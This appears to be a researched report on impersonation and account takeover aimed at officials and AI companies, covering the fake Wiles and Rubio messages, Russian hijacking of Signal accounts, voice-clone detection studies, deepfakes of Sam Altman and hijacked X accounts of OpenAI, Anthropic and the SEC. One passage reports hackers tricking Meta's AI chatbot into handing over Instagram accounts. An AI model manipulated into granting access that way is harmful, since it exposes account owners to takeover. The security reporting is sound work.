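The White House first learned of the impostor when several recipients contacted it to ask whether the messages were real. This out-of-band verification worked because senators, governors and chief executives already had other ways to reach Wiles's office.

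Some recipients at first took the texts for official requests. Published reports do not mention anyone sending money or losing an account, but recipients who never became suspicious had no reason to call the White House. The impostor was therefore probably more successful than the known cases suggest.

FBI officials told the White House they did not think a foreign country was involved, according to the Journal report quoted by Townhall. The cash request fits ordinary fraud, although the authorities have not named a suspect. The FBI later briefed congressional staff on securing their phones. Krebs on Security (2025), a cybersecurity news site, reported that Senator Ron Wyden thought the bureau should do more to recommend protections that most phones already include. Those protections could make a contact list harder to steal, but would not help the people on a list already stolen.

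### The false Marco Rubio

In mid-June 2025 someone opened a Signal account with the display name "marco.rubio@state.gov". They contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress, according to a State Department cable quoted in CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows*. At least two received voicemails on Signal, and one received a text inviting them to talk there.

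The display name looked like a State Department email address but was not a working one, according to ASIS International, an association for security professionals. A recipient who took it for a real address would have thought the State Department had vouched for the account.

A Signal message from Rubio, who was and still is secretary of state, was believable. In March 2025 officials had accidentally added the journalist Jeffrey Goldberg to a Signal group in which Rubio, the vice president and others discussed plans to strike targets in Yemen. Anyone who followed the news knew that Rubio used the app for serious business, which may have helped the impostor as much as recordings of Rubio's speeches.

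Voicemail also suits a cloned voice because the impostor can write the script in advance, generate the speech as many times as necessary and send the best version. A live caller has to answer questions, which caused trouble for the person impersonating Wiles.

An official who would not be named told the Associated Press that the hoaxes had failed and were "not very sophisticated" (Lee, *State Department warns diplomats of AI impostor posing as Marco Rubio*, 2025). Goldman (2025), writing in Fortune, found no public evidence that the messages had fooled any recipient. Neither Lee nor CBS News explains how the State Department discovered the account, and ASIS International reported that the authorities had not identified the person behind it.

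The State Department sent the cable to all embassies and consulates on 3 July. It saw no direct cyber threat to its own systems, but warned that outsiders who were deceived could expose information it had shared with them. Foreign ministers and members of Congress hold a lot of this information, and the department cannot make them follow its security rules.

The same cable covered an unrelated campaign that began in April 2025. Hackers whom security companies linked to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service posed as a fictitious State Department official and invited think tank scholars, activists, journalists and former officials to a meeting. They wanted the targets to connect an outside application to their Gmail accounts, which would almost certainly have given the hackers lasting access.

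### The British prime minister's correspondent

Somebody used Wiles's name again in 2026, this time to reach Andy Burnham, the British prime minister. Politico broke the story on 17 August, when Burnham had been in office for less than a month, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *British leader reportedly exchanged messages with impostor of top White House official* (2026). According to one person briefed on the messages, cited in NOTUS's *UK Prime Minister Texted With a Susie Wiles Impersonator*, they were sent after he took office, and so within his first few weeks.

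Burnham was trying to build good relations with the White House at the time, so a message from Trump's chief of staff would have been welcome. He probably had few earlier messages from her to compare it with.

Burnham exchanged a few texts, quickly became suspicious and told the security authorities, a government official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The British embassy in Washington then raised the matter with the White House, fearing that someone had hacked Wiles's phone a second time, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UK Prime Minister Burnham messaged someone posing as top Donald Trump aide*. The White House denied that her devices were involved.

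Burnham said the exchange had "zero consequence", Nerozzi reported in *Burnham* (2026). He and his officials have an interest in describing it that way, and the messages are not public. But a short exchange that the victim reported himself is less likely to have done serious harm. Nerozzi also reported that ministers' phone numbers had appeared online, which could explain how the impostor reached Burnham, though no report establishes a connection.

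The earlier impersonation of Wiles had been in the news for more than a year, but Burnham still replied. The publicity may have helped him become suspicious.

### Captured messaging accounts

The impostors in these cases wrote from new accounts or unfamiliar numbers. Russian intelligence officers have been taking over real accounts. In March 2026 the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend US government networks, warned that hackers working with Russian intelligence had broken into thousands of accounts on messaging apps, mainly Signal. The targets included current and former US officials, military personnel, political figures and journalists. FBI and CISA's *Russian Intelligence Services Target Commercial Messaging Application Accounts* (2026) describes two methods, both of which start with a deceptive message, often in the name of the app's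 support service:

- The victim follows a link or scans a code that connects the hackers' device to the account. Messaging apps allow this so that people can read their messages on a laptop as well as a phone. The victim keeps using the account and may not notice the extra reader.
- The victim gives the hackers a verification code and PIN. The hackers move the account to their own device and the victim loses access.

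The hackers did not break the apps' encryption. It stops outsiders from reading messages sent between devices, but it cannot protect a conversation once the victim has let the hackers' device into it.

By June the hackers were also asking for backup recovery keys, which unlock stored copies of old messages. A stolen key still works if the victim opens a new account with the same phone number, so the victim has to generate a new key, though this does not remove a backup that the hackers have already downloaded. FBI and CISA's *Russian Intelligence Services Continue to Target Commercial Messaging Applications* (2026) attributes the campaign to officers of the Federal Security Service (FSB), Russia's domestic security agency, and to others working for the Russian military.

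Hackers who take over a real account avoid the problems that exposed the Wiles impostor, who apparently had her contacts but wrote from the wrong number and didn't know what she knew. As with a hijacked mailbox, they can write from the right account and read its old messages, so they can use real unfinished business as a pretext. They can also read what everyone else in the account's group chats has written.

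A connected device is probably better for reading messages quietly, since the owner may notice any that the hackers send. A full takeover is probably better for writing as the owner, who is locked out, though this works only until the owner warns people. The agencies do not report how often the Russian hackers posed as an account's owner. They say only that a captured account lets hackers message the owner's contacts and phish them too, and they do not link this campaign to the people impersonating US officials.

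In December, the FBI advised people contacted from a friend's new number to confirm it through a platform the friend has already used. That works against someone impersonating Rubio, but it fails if hackers control the friend's account on the old platform. The joint alert in March recommended using a different means of communication altogether and checking group chats for duplicate members.

### What US law covers

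Posing as a federal official was a crime long before voice cloning. Section 912 of the federal criminal code applies to anyone who pretends to be a US officer or employee and either acts as one or uses the pretence to demand or obtain money, a document or anything of value. The maximum sentence is three years, according to the U.S. Code's *Officer or employee of the United States* (2020). Courts have generally said the law is meant to protect people from fraud and to protect the reputation of the federal service, according to the Justice Department's *False Personation*.

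Someone can break Section 912 with a cloned voice as easily as with a forged letter. An impostor who poses as Rubio and asks for a copy of a passport has demanded a document, but one who only chats about trade policy is a harder case, because prosecutors would have to show that he "acted as" the official. The section does not cover state officials, and using the name of a former official such as Lynne Parker is not in itself a claim to hold a federal post. Other laws, including those against hacking, could still apply to the stolen logins.

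Federal prosecutors rarely use section 912. In the fiscal year that began in October 2025, they had brought 21 prosecutions and obtained 16 convictions by June 2026, according to *Officer or employee of the United States* by TRAC, which tracks federal enforcement. The main difficulty is finding the impostor, and a longer sentence would not solve it. The authorities had not identified whoever impersonated Rubio, and American courts cannot reach FSB officers while they stay in Russia.

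In 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted a rule against impersonating governments and businesses. Violators may have to pay refunds and civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, according to the FTC. But the false claim must be material, which the Code of Federal Regulations defines as likely to affect someone's choices or conduct concerning goods or services. A fake bill from an AI company would fit that description, but a message from someone posing as Rubio to ask a governor about foreign policy probably would not. In 2024 the commission was also considering extending the rule to impersonation of individuals, according to Legal Dive.

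Members of Congress have proposed several laws aimed at AI:

- Representative Yassamin Ansari introduced the AI Impersonation Prevention Act on 23 July 2025, less than three weeks after the Rubio cable. It would add a separate offence of using AI to impersonate a federal official. A discussion draft of the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Impersonation Prevention Act of 2025* (2025), requires "materially false or misleading content" but no demand for money or documents, which would cover the impostor who only chats. It exempts clearly labelled satire. The draft's proposed maximum of three years matches the existing law.
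- The AI Fraud Deterrence Act would allow fines of up to $1 million for using AI to impersonate government officials, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office (2025).
- The AI Fraud Accountability Act would make it an offence to use a highly realistic digital impersonation of a real or imaginary person to defraud someone, according to Sen. Lisa Blunt Rochester's office's *Senators Blunt Rochester and Sheehy Introduce AI Fraud Accountability Act* (2026).

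Rep. Ansari's office (2025) argued that no clear federal law prohibits the malicious use of AI. That is fair for AI in general, but the argument is weaker for impersonation of officials, because section 912 already covers most of the cases that cause alarm.

None of the three bills had become law by the summer of 2026. Modern Action's *Contact Congress about H.R. 4628* listed Ansari's bill as still in committee, and on 3 August Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed the other two as introduced. In June, the Senate Judiciary Committee advanced a wider bill that would require online platforms to remove deepfakes that the person shown had not licensed, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). This would do little about private voicemails. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January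 2027 will lapse.

### Officials who also deal with AI companies

The FBI found impostors posing as White House staff, cabinet members and members of Congress, all of whom make AI policy. Collins and Treene report that the person impersonating Wiles sent messages to major chief executives, but they do not say which ones, so it is unknown whether any of them ran an AI company. The head of an AI company would have had strong reasons to answer quickly, because one official's decision can matter greatly to such a company, as when the defence secretary designated Anthropic a supply chain risk.

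An impersonator could also use the topics in the FBI's alert to approach an AI company. Export controls on AI chips are part of both trade and security policy, so a question about them from a supposed official would seem routine. Without stealing a password, the impersonator could learn what the company plans to ask for or how it expects to respond to a new rule.

The FBI's alerts and the news reports about Wiles and Rubio do not mention anyone impersonating an AI regulator or an AI safety institute. This is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because the FBI did not name the impersonated officials. The closest case described so far is that of Parker, a former White House technology official.

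Impostors could find it useful to pose as staff of a technical agency. In June 2026 a House committee voted 29 to 0 for a bill on the NIST centre formerly called the US AI Safety Institute. The bill tells the centre to measure the risks of frontier AI and to help government exchange information with outside organisations, according to Rep. Foushee's office (2026). AI companies would expect detailed questions from the centre, but few of their employees would know its staff's voices, so an impostor might not need to clone one.

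A company can prepare for impersonation of officials by agreeing with each agency who may ask for information and which numbers to call back. The senators and executives who doubted the person posing as Wiles could check with the White House because they already knew how to reach it. An engineer needs the callback number in advance to check a call from an unfamiliar agency.

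## Copies of Sam Altman and what a public record adds

Unlike a little-known agency scientist, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is familiar to people who have never met him. They know his voice, face and many of his opinions from years of interviews. If fame greatly increases the risk of impersonation, he should be among the people most affected.

### A film, an app and a warning

The director Adam Bhala Lough had promised film studios an interview with Altman, who did not return his calls, texts or emails. Lough made a deepfake of Altman instead, as Nolan reported in *A filmmaker deepfaked Sam Altman for his movie about AI* (2026). He already had the idea, and he decided to go ahead after a dispute between OpenAI and the actress Scarlett Johansson over a ChatGPT voice that sounded like hers. He reasoned that if Altman had done this to Johansson, he could do the same to Altman. OpenAI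 said it had used a professional voice actor, but it removed the voice.

Lough went to India to create the copy, hired an actor to play Altman and used ChatGPT to generate a script. The film, *Deepfaking Sam Altman*, opened in January 2026. It isn't an impersonation, because the fake is disclosed in its title and nobody acted on the false Altman's authority, but it is a useful trial of how far an outsider can get without the subject's help. Lough called the script "surprisingly good" and grew attached to the chatbot behind the character, which he nicknamed SamBot, but he said he had learned little or nothing about Altman. One film is thin evidence, and Lough wasn't testing accuracy, but his experience suggests that a person's looks and voice are the easy part to copy.

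OpenAI's Sora app, launched in autumn 2025, let users scan their faces and make AI videos of themselves. They could also let others use their faces, according to iAfrica. On 24 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it was closing the app, which had "raised alarms in Hollywood and elsewhere", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026). The decision had more to do with resources than with deepfakes. Sora used a lot of scarce computing power, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026), and the company wanted to concentrate on other products. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* gave 26 April as the last day for the app and website, and 24 September for the service that let other companies' software use the model.

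A consent requirement like Sora's protects people only on the services that have one. Fraudsters can use capable video tools from other companies, so Sora's closure probably did little to reduce fraud. If public figures let everyone use their faces, harmless fakes of them would also become common. Viewers might then be slower to believe a malicious fake, but also slower to believe a genuine recording.

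Altman himself has warned about voice cloning. At a Federal Reserve conference in Washington on 22 July 2025, he said it terrified him that some banks still accepted a customer's voiceprint as authentication. "AI has fully defeated that," he said, according to Associated Press' *Sam Altman says financial industry faces a massive ‘fraud crisis’* (2025). These banks ask callers to say a phrase, which a computer compares with a stored sample of the customer's voice. Altman expected convincing copies of people on video calls to come next. He said OpenAI was holding back its own technology but somebody else would release an equivalent, according to Lichtenberg's *AI’s voice mimicking software is so powerful that Sam Altman is terrified* (2025).

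Altman was right to worry, though the problem was not new. *Single and Multi-Speaker Cloned Voice Detection* (2023) had already noted reports that cloned voices could get past banks' voice checks. The Fed had also encountered impostors itself, when a fake Zelensky called its chair.

### How much audio a clone needs

Engineers have been converting one person's voice into another's for decades. Voice cloning became easier with software that can copy a speaker who was not in its training data. Such a system learns from many speakers how voices vary, so a new sample only has to show where that voice fits in the range. By 2023, these systems needed between a few seconds and a few minutes of audio.

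Later experiments used similarly small amounts of audio. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 speakers from each speaker's answers to two prompts, using a commercial ElevenLabs service that cost as little as $5 a month. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, gave ElevenLabs' software about four minutes of speech per speaker. At the end of 2025 the computer scientist Siwei Lyu wrote that a few seconds of audio were enough for a convincing clone, with natural rhythm, pauses and breathing (Lyu, *2026 will be the year you get fooled by a deepfake*, 2025).

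A thousand hours of Altman's interviews would therefore probably make a voice clone sound little more like him than one good clip would. This is an inference, because none of these experiments compared a clone made from seconds of audio with a clone of the same speaker made from hours. But a large archive lets an impostor choose a clean recording, or one in which the speaker sounds hurried or upset.

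### Whether listeners can tell

Barrington and colleagues tested whether listeners could tell who was speaking and, in a second experiment, whether a voice was real. In the first experiment, 304 people heard pairs of recordings and judged whether the same person was talking in both. Nobody told them that some voices were synthetic. The typical listener answered "same" for every pair of real recordings from one speaker, for 83% of pairs in which one recording was a clone, and for 11% of pairs from two different people with similar voices.

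Tang and Groh's listeners were much worse at matching real recordings, perhaps because interviews and podcasts vary in sound. Barrington and colleagues' speakers recorded themselves answering prompts, so each person probably used one microphone in one room. Phone calls also vary in quality, so Tang and Groh's result may be closer to what happens in practice.

In Barrington and colleagues' second experiment, another 300 people heard single recordings and had to label each one real or AI-generated. Several other teams have since asked the same question:

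- Lavan and colleagues played 50 British listeners 40 human voices and clones of the same 40 speakers. They first removed breaths, clicks and background noise from all the recordings.
- Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, reused Lavan and colleagues' voices with 172 people aged 18 to 30, who could play each recording only once.
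- Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, ran an online game in which 1,768 players judged speech from 138 synthetic systems, old and new, mixed with real recordings.

Guessing would give 50% in each column below.

| Experiment | Listeners | Correct on synthetic voices | Correct on real voices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | 300 | 61% | 67% |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones and real voices only | 50 | 42% | 62% |
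| Ivory and colleagues | 172 | 51% | 56% |
| Müller and Choong | 1,768 | 71% | 64% |

Müller and Choong's players look the most skilled, but many of the systems in the game were old. Against commercial products, which an impostor would be more likely to use, the players were right 61% of the time. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) reports that a large share of earlier studies found 60% to 80% accuracy on voice clones. The lower results from Lavan's and Ivory's teams suggest that accuracy falls below that range for good commercial clones that have been tidied up a little.

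Only one of the recent tests used scam calls. Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, wrote four scripts about bank fraud, tax fraud, lotteries and prizes, and had both people and AI voices read them. Listeners were right only 37.5% of the time, but the sample of 22 participants and two human speakers is too small to show that people do worse than guessing. The AI voices were stock voices that did not copy anyone in particular.

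Ivory and colleagues found that participants' confidence in an answer was a modest guide to whether it was right for faces, but no guide at all for voices. Müller and Choong's players improved slightly with practice, from 67% in their first five rounds to 71% after fifteen, but the game told them the right answer every time, and people don't get that feedback on a phone call.

Their most worrying result is that players correctly accepted only 64% of real recordings in 2026, down from 73% in a similar game in 2021, while accuracy on fakes hardly changed. Müller and Choong conclude that people have become more suspicious of all recorded speech. That is plausible, but the two games used some different recordings. Lavan and colleagues found another possible explanation. Their listeners accepted the same human voices as human 81% of the time when the other voices were obviously artificial, but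 only 62% of the time when the others were good clones. Hearing good fakes alongside real voices may therefore make the real ones sound doubtful, even to people whose general attitude hasn't changed.

The person on the phone has an advantage over these volunteers because they can keep the caller talking. Longer and unscripted recordings were easier to judge in Barrington and colleagues' main experiment. In the 2024 preprint of their paper, they suggested asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions. The evidence for this is weak, since a follow-up with 30 listeners could not separate the effect of length from that of spontaneity. But the advice fits the Susie Wiles case, in which the impostor's questions gave them away.

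### Knowing the voice

OpenAI's staff may have heard Altman speak hundreds of times, while most volunteers in these experiments had never heard the speakers before. Knowing a voice probably makes it easier to spot a clone. *Creation and Detection of German Voice Deepfakes* (2021) tested 102 people on clones of a professor's voice. Two groups of students who knew the professor caught 55% and 63% of the clones, and everyone else caught 27%. The students were also younger, more motivated and more used to computers, so familiarity may not explain the whole gap. Cloning software has also improved greatly since 2021.

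A more recent experiment had a different purpose but suggests the same thing. In *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design*, Kuch, van Lier and colleagues (2026) cloned the voices of a lecturer and two social media creators and gave them to animated characters. The audience was the lecturer's students and the creators' followers. Followers often recognised the voice but pointed out where it differed from the original.

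Because Altman is famous, many people know his voice slightly. They may be the easiest to fool, because they know enough to recognise him but not enough to notice a wrong inflection. This is a guess, since the 2021 experiment compared people who knew the voice well with people who mostly did not know it.

### Faces and video calls

An impostor needs even less material to copy a face. The University of Florida (2026) described a study in which participants did no better than chance at spotting fake faces in photographs. With video, they were correct about two-thirds of the time, perhaps because they noticed odd movements and timing. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), 195 people watched clips with sound and correctly identified 72% of the deepfakes and 79% of the real videos. They felt equally confident in both cases.

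Viewers don't seem to be much better at spotting fakes of famous people. *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* found that people could not tell real photographs of familiar faces from ones generated with ChatGPT and its image tool. *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* found that people who knew the actor in a video were no better at spotting the deepfake, though it tested only one clip.

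A live video call is harder to fake because the software must keep up with the impostor's movements. *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking* (2025) describes two ways of swapping faces. The first needs only one decent photograph of the person. It took 11 or 12 minutes to process ten minutes of high-definition video, so it could easily run in real time at a lower resolution. The second, DeepFaceLive, gives better results at high resolution but needs a model of the particular face. Such models already exist for some celebrities, which saves the impostor some preparation. An unknown researcher with one photograph on a staff page is also exposed to the first method, especially since small, blurry images are normal on video calls.

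All the viewing experiments above used finished photographs or recordings, so they do not measure how well people spot fakes on a live call. A participant could ask the other person a question, but might feel too awkward to do so. Deepfakes have worked on at least one live call, which cost the engineering firm Arup about $25 million. Lyu expected that in 2026 impostors would start using synthetic callers that respond in real time. An impostor can also avoid having to fake a face by keeping his camera off, as the false Umerov did.

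### What a long record does add

An impostor has to supply the words for a voice clone, and a long public record helps in choosing them. The voice alone conveys little of the speaker's personality. In Kuch and colleagues' experiments, listeners' ratings of the animated character's personality moved only slightly towards their ratings of the real speaker. The character's stiff face put many participants off, so the result may not apply fully to a phone call. But it supports the view that an impostor has to get the person's manner from something other than the sound of their voice.

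Language models make it easier to turn a public record into a script. Lough did this with ChatGPT, and the result held his attention through weeks of filming. It could not have given him Altman's private views, since a model that learns from public text can only recombine what is in it. But an impostor who wants one signature or document needs only a few minutes of plausible conversation, and Lough's SamBot kept up a conversation for much longer.

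Software can also hold the conversation. Bhatti and colleagues describe ViKing, which joins a language model to synthetic speech and a phone line. In controlled experiments, it got people to reveal sensitive information at substantial rates. Giving such a system a public figure's opinions and habits of speech looks feasible, but it is harder to say how much difference that would make, since ordinary scam scripts already work on some people.

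A single public exchange can give an impostor a pretext. At the Fed conference, Michelle Bowman, the vice chair for supervision, answered Altman's warning by saying the two sides might think about "partnering on" new ways to verify people. A message in his name to a bank regulator the next week, following up on that offer, would have sounded natural. Anyone who read the news could have written it without using a voice clone or having heard his other interviews. Such pretexts go out of date quickly, so a person's latest public remarks may be more useful to an impostor than years of older ones.

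### Who would believe a false Altman

Fame matters most when the target is a member of the public. Someone who doesn't follow AI may still recognise Altman and trust an investment he appears to recommend. According to *Deepfake Crypto Scams* (Stone, 2026), the FBI's report on internet crime in 2025 warns of fraudsters who use "AI-generated videos and voices of celebrities, CEOs, or trusted figures" to sell false investments. Victims reported losing more than $632 million to AI-linked investment fraud, about twenty times the AI-linked losses from business email compromise.

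The comparison exaggerates the effect of fame, because some investment frauds use faces that nobody knows. Stone describes a gang in Hong Kong that invented a woman with an AI-generated face and took more than $46 million. But an unknown researcher's face would be of little use in an advertisement that depends on viewers recognising it.

Fame matters much less inside a company, because employees already know who their chief executive is and are used to hearing from him. Richardson (2026), who advises companies in crises, argues in *Boards aren't ready for the AI age* that every podcast and keynote gives attackers more material. His own example shows the limits of this argument. Fraudsters set up a WhatsApp account with the photograph of an advertising company's chief executive, cloned his voice from YouTube footage and asked a senior colleague to fund a new business. The colleague refused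 and the company lost nothing. One video would have been enough to make the clone, and the clone didn't help the fraudsters once the request seemed wrong.

Fame also offers some protection. A famous person has assistants, a press office and journalists who will call to ask whether a video is real, so a public fake may not last long. Most people would be surprised to get a personal message from Altman and could reasonably doubt it for that reason alone. Recipients with doubts also know whom to call, as Susie Wiles's contacts did. An AI safety researcher with a few hundred readers may have no press office, and colleagues who receive a false message may not think to mention it, so the researcher might not find out for months.

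This protection is weaker in private, because a press office can't deny a phone call it never hears about. Denials also become less useful if people grow suspicious of real recordings. If Altman had to announce urgently that OpenAI was withdrawing a dangerous model, some of the audience might wait for confirmation. This problem is likely to affect famous people more often because more fakes of them circulate.

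People well known in a small field may be in the worst position. Their names are enough to get a reply from other specialists, but few people outside the field would notice a fake or report it. Lynne Parker fits this description better than Altman. She knew of only two people who had received the emails in her name.

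## Hijacked accounts of OpenAI staff and the US securities regulator

Checking the sender can expose a lookalike account but not a hijacked one, in public posts as well as email. On the evening of 23 September 2024, someone took over OpenAI's news account on X (formerly Twitter) and told its followers they could claim a new cryptocurrency token. The account's name, history and gold checkmark, which X gives to verified organisations, were all real.

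Hackers who hijack a public account can reach all its followers at once, whereas with a private messaging account they deceive the owner's contacts one conversation at a time. Journalists and investors may also be watching the public account for news.

### False tokens from real accounts

Hijackers had been using OpenAI accounts this way for more than a year, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI News Account on X Compromised, Sends Crypto Posts* (2024). They briefly took over the accounts of then chief technology officer Mira Murati in June 2023 and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki in June 2024. On Sunday 22 September 2024, someone used researcher Jason Wei's account to announce a token called $OPENAI. Hijackers took over the news account the next day.

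In the Monday posts, the hijackers said all OpenAI users could claim some of the first tokens, and that holding them would give access to the company's future test programmes. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *OpenAI Twitter account once again hacked and used to promote scam token* describes a link to a malicious site that invited visitors to connect their wallets, the software that controls a person's cryptocurrency. According to Morse (2024), in *OpenAI’s X account pushed a fake token*, the site imitated OpenAI's own and seemed designed to steal the wallets' contents.

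The posts went up on OpenAI's news account at about 7 p.m. in New York, and some users could still see them an hour later. Bloomberg gave no figure for victims' losses. It reported that a member of OpenAI's security staff had warned employees that morning of a rise in account takeovers and shared a guide to securing their accounts. Bloomberg did not explain how the hijackers got in, so it is unclear whether the guide would have stopped them. OpenAI could only advise staff about their personal accounts, but it controlled the settings of the news account.

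Hijackers also took over Anthropic's X account on 17 December 2024 and used it to promote a token called CLAUDE. This time people could buy the token. *Anthropic’s X Account Hacked As Scammers Promote Fake ‘CLAUDE’ Token* (Shahid, 2024) reports that the hijackers collected about $100,000 from speculators, a figure taken from public records of cryptocurrency transactions, and sold off 10% of the supply. CryptoRank (2024) gives a similar figure and adds that Anthropic noticed early and quickly regained control. This did not protect the buyers, because the price of one of the promoted coins jumped at once and the hijackers sold just as fast.

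That month, hijackers also took over the X accounts of the AI coding assistant Cursor and of Alex Blania, co-founder of the cryptocurrency project World. ForkLog reported that the hijackers had emailed the owners, posing as X's support service and urging them to follow a link to reset their access. ForkLog's list of victims does not include Anthropic, whose account may have been hijacked in some other way.

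### Takeovers in 2026

The closest cases from 2026 involve people at the edge of the AI industry. On 13 July someone hijacked the X account of Brian Chesky, Airbnb's chief executive, and posted a long thread in favour of turning assets such as stocks into digital tokens. Chesky has more than 1.2 million followers and was preparing to start an AI lab (Ventresca, *Airbnb CEO Brian Chesky’s X account was hijacked*, 2026).

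Readers noticed that something was wrong with the writing, but because the account was genuine, they blamed Chesky rather than a hijacker. They accused him of posting "AI slop", and a communications strategist warned that chief executives damage trust this way. The AI-detection tool Pangram rated the thread 100% AI-generated, but this didn't show who had posted it, since a chief executive can also publish AI-written text. X secured the account on Tuesday evening, more than a day after the takeover began.

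In November 2026 the web developer Chris Coyier lost control of his X account to someone posing as an OpenAI sales executive. Coyier (2026) writes in *The Idiot Files* that the impostor praised a product his company had just launched and proposed a meeting. The impostor's X account was verified and matched a believable LinkedIn profile. Coyier saw a notice on X that the username had changed recently, but discounted it. The scheduling link led to the real Calendly, a common service for booking meetings. After he picked a time, the site sent him back to X to approve an app that asked for far more access than a calendar needs, and he approved it.

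Whoever controlled the app could then post as Coyier without knowing his password. A login code would not have prevented this, because he was already logged in and gave the permission himself. The hackers who posed as a State Department official in 2025 wanted the same kind of permission for Gmail accounts. Friends alerted Coyier quickly, and he removed the app and deleted the posts. He reported the false contact to X, which found no breach of its rules.

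Hijackers can also get an account through a careless support service or phone company, even if the owner is careful. Hackers tricked Meta's AI chatbot into giving them access to prominent Instagram accounts, including Barack Obama's, according to Cawley's *Hackers Gained Access to Instagram Accounts by Tricking Meta AI* (2026). In September the US Justice Department was working with X to identify the people behind an attempted password-recovery attack on hundreds of thousands of users, Williams reported in *DOJ, X hunt hackers targeting hundreds of thousands of users* (2026).

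### The false approval of Bitcoin funds

A phone company's mistake led to the most consequential of these takeovers, that of an account belonging to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets. In January 2024, cryptocurrency traders were eagerly awaiting the SEC's decision on whether to let exchanges list spot bitcoin exchange-traded funds, which hold bitcoin and sell shares that trade like stocks.

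Eric Council Jr. of Alabama used a forged identity card at an AT&T store to pose as the person whose phone line was linked to the SEC's X account. He persuaded an employee to give him a replacement SIM card, the chip that ties a phone number to a particular phone. This is known as a SIM swap. According to the Department of Justice's *Alabama Man Sentenced in Hack of SEC X Account*, he then received the account's password reset codes and passed them to his partners. If the store had called the line first, it would probably have reached a phone still in the SEC's hands and had good reason to refuse.

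The SEC (2024) published a timeline of what followed on 9 January, in US Eastern time:

- Shortly after 4:00 p.m., the intruder gained access to the account.
- At 4:11, the intruder posted that the SEC had approved the funds, and about two minutes later added a post reading only "$BTC", the symbol for bitcoin.
- At 4:26, SEC press staff used the account of the chair, Gary Gensler, to warn that the post was false.
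- At 4:42, after deleting the false post, staff published a correction on the SEC's own account.

The false post was therefore up for at most 31 minutes. The SEC does not say exactly when staff deleted it, but Scripps News counted over 35,000 likes and 26,000 reposts in 18 minutes, which suggests it was still up just after the warning. The post included a graphic with an invented quotation from Gensler. According to Financial Advisor, a trade magazine, CNN and MarketWatch reported the approval as real, so the false news also reached people who never looked at X.

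Bitcoin rose by more than $1,000 after the fake post and fell by more than $2,000 after the correction, according to the Justice Department. The SEC approved the funds the next day (Help Net Security, *SEC’s X account hacked to post fake news of Bitcoin ETF approval*, 2024). The hijackers needed no inside knowledge to predict the approval, because so many people already expected it.

The SEC said afterwards that it announces its decisions on its website and that its social media posts only repeat them. Anyone who opened the site at 4:15 should have found no approval there, which could have exposed the post as false within a minute, but thousands of people shared it anyway. Traders who expect a price to jump lose money by checking first, and a missing web page is easy to explain as a delay.

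The SEC believes that the intruder lost access at some point between 4:40 and 5:30, so the intruder may still have been able to post when the correction appeared at 4:42. Readers could not have told from the SEC's account alone which message to believe. The warning from Gensler's account helped because the intruder did not control that account, though it was on the same social network.

### Login protection and the conviction

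X's support staff switched off multifactor authentication on the SEC's account in July 2023 at the SEC's request, after employees had trouble logging in, and it stayed off until after the attack. Wyden and Lummis (2024), a Democratic and a Republican senator, asked the SEC's inspector general to investigate. Dark Reading's *SEC X Account Hack Draws Senate Outrage* reports that senators called the lapse "inexcusable".

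The criticism is fair, but turning on the protection might not have been enough. If the second proof had been a code sent by text, Council would have received it through the swapped SIM card, along with the reset codes. The Justice Department describes defeating this kind of protection as the purpose of SIM swapping. An authentication app or hardware key would have been much stronger, because neither depends on who controls the phone number.

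The FBI arrested Council in October 2024. He pleaded guilty in February 2025 to conspiracy to commit aggravated identity theft and access device fraud, according to the Department of Justice's *Alabama Man Sentenced to 14 Months*. In May a judge sentenced him to 14 months in prison and three years of supervised release, and ordered him to forfeit $50,000, about what he had earned from SIM swapping. His guilty plea did not include the offence of posing as a federal official.

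In its announcements, the Justice Department did not name Council's partners, including whoever wrote the false post, or say how much anyone made by trading on it. Council visited a shop in person and left evidence there, which may be why the authorities found him but have not found the person who impersonated Marco Rubio.

### Why the regulator's post did more

The people who hijacked OpenAI's news account and the SEC's account both gained the ability to publish under a trusted name for less than an hour or slightly longer. The OpenAI hijackers could take money only from people who followed the link and connected a wallet. The price of the CLAUDE token jumped, but only people who chose to buy a coin they had just heard of were exposed.

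The people who hijacked the SEC's account announced a decision that only the SEC could make, about an asset that millions of people already owned, and asked nothing of anyone. The price moved for all of those owners, including the ones who hadn't seen the post or didn't believe it. Even a trader who correctly doubted the post could have lost money by betting against it too early.

Audience size doesn't explain the difference. Chesky's hijackers could reach his 1.2 million followers for more than a day, but Chesky has no authority over stock or bitcoin trading, and his readers mostly argued about his prose.

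### A false notice about an AI model

None of the hijackers who took over OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts announced a model recall or an enforcement action. People's reaction to such a post has to be inferred from the cases above, and probably depends on what the hijacker announces.

A fake announcement of a new model would work much like the token posts. The people who hijacked OpenAI staff accounts were already offering access to future products, and "try our new model" would be a more believable reason to follow a link than a token offer. It would mainly endanger people who entered a login or downloaded something. Others would look for the model in the product they already use, fail to find it and move on.

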